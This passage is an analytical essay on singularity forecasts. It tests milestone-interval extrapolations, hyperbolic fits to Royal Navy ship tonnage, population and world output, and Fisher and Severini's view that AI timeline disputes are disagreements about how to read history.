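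The ratios vary widely around the average, which depends only on the first and last intervals because the ones between them cancel out. They range from 0.15 to 1. The lowest comes from the wait between agriculture and writing, which was much shorter than the preceding wait between rock art and agriculture. The highest comes from two consecutive intervals of 46 years. A straight line through the logarithms of all 13 intervals gives a similar ratio, 0.43, but it makes the last interval 13 years instead of 28, and it ends in 2033.

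The last three intervals are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the average ratio of each interval to the one before is the square root of 28/46, or 0.78. If they keep shrinking at that rate, the time left is 28 × 0.78/0.22, or about 99 years, and the series converges in 2122. Using only the last two intervals gives a ratio of 0.61 and a date of 2067. If the intervals stop shrinking, milestones arrive in 2051, 2079 and every 28 years after that, and there is no singularity.

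These cases differ much less on when the next milestone arrives than on when the singularity does. The milestone comes in 2036 if the ratio is 0.45, in 2045 if it is 0.78, and in 2051 if the intervals stay the same. Modis's own forecast of about 2050 is almost the same as the last date. Someone who accepts his list could therefore have some evidence about the 0.45 ratio by the mid-2040s, but could not yet tell whether the singularity will come in 2122 or never.

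### The same rule in earlier centuries

We can also cut the list short and ask what the rule would have predicted at each milestone:

| Last milestone on the list | Last interval | Ratio | Singularity | Next milestone, forecast | Next milestone, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, 1513 | 928 years | 0.42 | 2186 | 1903 | 1800 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1800 | 287 years | 0.40 | 1995 | 1916 | 1903 |
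| Modern physics, 1903 | 103 years | 0.40 | 1971 | 1944 | 1949 |
| Nuclear energy, 1949 | 46 years | 0.40 | 1980 | 1968 | 1995 |
| Internet, 1995 | 46 years | 0.44 | 2031 | 2015 | 2023 |
| AI, 2023 | 28 years | 0.45 | 2046 | 2036 | |

The rule fails badly at predicting when the series will end. Applied in 1800, it predicts infinitely many milestones by 1995, but the list has three between those dates. Applied in 1903, it predicts infinitely many by 1971, but the list has one. Applied in 1949, it predicts infinitely many by 1980, but the list has none. It is better at predicting the next milestone, with errors of 13, 5, 27 and 8 years from 1800 onwards.

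The table also shows why the dates tend to be close. With a ratio between 0.40 and 0.45, the time left is between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the last interval. A forecast whose last interval is a few decades long therefore puts the singularity within a few decades. The prehistoric milestones help determine the ratio, but the last interval affects the date far more.

The list's compilers chose and dated its milestones knowing what came later, so this is not a record of what people would actually have predicted. Someone writing in 1800, like Franklin in Kelly's example, would probably have listed more recent events and found the singularity even closer.

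### What ships did after their singularity

A measured quantity avoids the problem of choosing events. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the Royal Navy's largest fighting ships from 1637 to 1876, using an old measure of tonnage based on length and width. The record-breaking ships lie close to the curve

tonnage = K/(t* − t)^(1/3),

where K is a constant and the end date t* is about 1869. On this curve, tonnage doubles whenever the time left falls to an eighth. If we scale the curve to match the *Hibernia* of 1804, which measured 2,530 tons, it gives about 1,840 tons for 1701 and 3,960 for 1852. The actual record-holders measured 1,883 and 3,759 tons.

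The data seem to misdate the last ship, the *Inflexible*, listing it under 1867 when the navy launched it in 1876. The hyperbola doesn't depend on this mistake, since a curve of the same shape through only the ships of 1701 and 1852 ends in about 1874. But with the correct date, the navy's largest ship came after the supposed singularity and measured just 8,946 tons.

Ship size hardly changed around the predicted date. The *Minotaur* of 1863 displaced 10,690 tons, and the *Dreadnought* of 1875 displaced 10,886. Growth then resumed, with battleships of about 14,000 tons in the 1890s and the 44,500-ton *Vanguard* in 1946. By these figures, displacement doubled about every 44 years between 1804 and 1863, and about every 40 years after that. The series ended with the *Vanguard* because the British navy stopped building battleships.

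The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, displaced 32,160 tons, several times as much as any earlier ship. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) had the impression that little happened for a while afterwards, and later records mostly support this. *The Evolution of Size*, from The Great Ocean Liners, lists a liner of 10,499 gross tons in 1889 and one of 14,349 in 1897, both well below the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915.

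According to Titanic Belfast's *Oceanic (II) Fact File*, the *Oceanic* was the first ship longer than the *Great Eastern*, and the *Celtic* broke the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage record in 1901. A notice on Maritime History of the Great Lakes gives the *Celtic* a displacement of 36,700 tons, only 14 per cent more than the *Great Eastern*'s. The supertanker *Seawise Giant*, which entered service in 1979, displaced about twenty times as much as the *Great Eastern*, and no ship has since displaced more.

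How surprising the *Great Eastern*'s tonnage looks depends on the curve. AI Impacts put it 416 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola. The hyperbola was due to reach infinite tonnage in 11 years, so a ship of any size could have been at most 11 years ahead of it. Korotayev's milestone curves have the same weakness now. They are so close to their end date that any sudden rush of inventions in 2027 would fit them.

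AI Impacts doesn't know why ship size followed a hyperbola, though iron hulls probably explain a jump in 1860. Grace wonders whether the forces behind the trend pushed shipbuilders to follow the curve until they hit some limit. The hyperbolic growth gave way to a pause and then to ordinary growth. This shows that a trend can fit a hyperbola well for a century and a half without leading to an explosion or a lasting decline, though it is only one technology and naval budgets influenced much of the data.

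### Events, periods and curves

Forecasters disagree about which events count as milestones, but only the recent ones affect the predicted date much, as with Schmidhuber's list. Removing fire from the 2026 list moves its end date of 2046 by less than a year, while removing the Internet moves it to about 2085. If we keep the Internet but date AI to 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, the singularity should have arrived in 2025.

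The choice of period matters even when the numbers come from measurements. Bellina and colleagues fit a hyperbola to world population from 1000 to 2020 and get an end date of 2084, compared with von Foerster's 2026. They give this date an error of only 0.6 years, but that figure doesn't reflect how far population growth had already slowed below the curve's rate. They make the curve pass through the 2020 population, where it rises by 1.6 per cent a year, while the actual growth rate was just under 1 per cent.

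Bellina and colleagues get 2048 for world output from 700 to 2018, while an earlier fit that they cite gave 2005. Their date is close to Roodman's 2047, but the two are not independent, since both rely partly on Maddison's estimates and use almost the same formula. Both forecasts also overstate recent growth. A curve of this shape that ends in 2048 requires output to have grown by about 7 per cent a year in 2018, more than twice the actual rate. Bellina and colleagues give 3.6 per cent, which is much closer to the actual rate, but only because they lost a factor of two in solving their equation.

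The choice of curve can make the largest difference. The five intervals since the Renaissance on Modis's 2026 list last 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. If we use only these intervals and assume each is a constant fraction of the one before, the fraction is 0.56 and the series converges in about 2058.

If the milestone rate grows exponentially in calendar time, its roughly tenfold rise between the middle of the first interval and the middle of the last means that it doubles about every 105 years. It would then reach one milestone a day around 3400, after a little over 13 more doublings, whereas on an S-curve it would never reach that rate.

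The exponential, the slower curve, fits these five intervals better than the constant fraction does. If we hold the first and last intervals fixed, the constant fraction gives 160, 90 and 50 years for the middle three, while the exponential gives 79, 48 and 36. The actual intervals were 103, 46 and 46 years. Over the whole list, though, the exponential fails, because it would make the wait between agriculture and writing far longer than the age of the universe. Which curve fits best therefore depends largely on the period the forecaster chooses.

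### Whether anything keeps the curve going

Von Foerster, Kurzweil and Roodman each explained why change should speed up by describing a loop in which growth produces more growth. Adams and Schmidhuber offered only a rule that describes the pattern.

When people know what causes a trend, they can check whether that cause is still operating. Demographers could see from falling birth rates that von Foerster's feedback loop was breaking down, even while population totals still fit his forecast. Nobody could have made a similar check for ship size, because nobody knew what caused its hyperbolic growth.

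Bellina and colleagues explain milestones as combinations of earlier things. This is plausible for inventions in any period, which makes it less useful for predicting when growth will depart from the curve. They acknowledge that their models leave out external limits, such as scarce resources, and that these limits are what change a system's course. Their models therefore can't predict when the departure will happen.

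The AI forecasts are based on an observable cause, machines doing the research that improves machines. This loop could fail for the same reasons that human research gets harder, but companies can measure it year by year. A forecast based on it doesn't require the last 700,000 years to follow any curve, so those years give it little support.

### How much is a matter of reading history?

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about history and technological change, not technical ones about AI. They identify three underlying questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. They think science can't prove any of the answers.

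Fisher and Severini say the disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis, their main example, is almost entirely about whether progress is exponential or halfway up an S-curve. Kurzweil says he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. Fisher and Severini also object that Modis treats S-curves as natural laws and applies them to very different processes. In their view, a model that takes the great events of history as given can't also explain them.

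This fits the milestone forecasts well. In the worked example, the same list gives 2046, 2122 or never, depending on the ratio, and the data don't show which ratio to use. Even a test that both sides accepted in advance might not settle the matter, because Kurzweil and Modis could agree to wait until 2036 and then disagree about whether a milestone had arrived.

It fits the forecasts from measured quantities less well. Even someone who reads history as a steady climb towards infinity has to accept that population left von Foerster's curve and that world output is growing at about half the rate that Roodman's curve requires. They can still argue that growth will pick up again, but that argument is about what would cause it to.

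Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds: stagnation if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, a steady state if they grow at the same pace, and singularity if they grow more slowly. Economists have made a similar comparison for several industries, between the difficulty of research and the effort that goes into it. Their estimates are rough and may not apply to AI, but they are evidence. The scheme doesn't specify which curve growth follows, and innovations could outpace bottlenecks forever without growth becoming infinite at any date.

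At one point they treat falling research productivity as the opposite of what believers in accelerating progress should expect. But Kurzweil's law concerns total progress, which also depends on how much research people do, so this part of the dispute is about research effort, which people can measure.

Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about expert opinion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects Kurzweil's extrapolations and relies on surveys of researchers instead. Fisher and Severini note that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and that one survey had a response rate of 31 per cent. The respondents could still be right, but if many of them already believed in accelerating progress, their answers were not independent support for it. A survey and a curve that both point to mid-century may therefore be partly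 the same evidence.

The forecasts might also affect the date. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantage of building superhuman machines first would be so great that people would compete to do it, and Fisher and Severini think belief in the inevitability of advanced AI strengthens that competition. Governments and companies that expect advanced AI soon may spend more to build it first, or agree to slow down. None of the curves in the table allow for either response.
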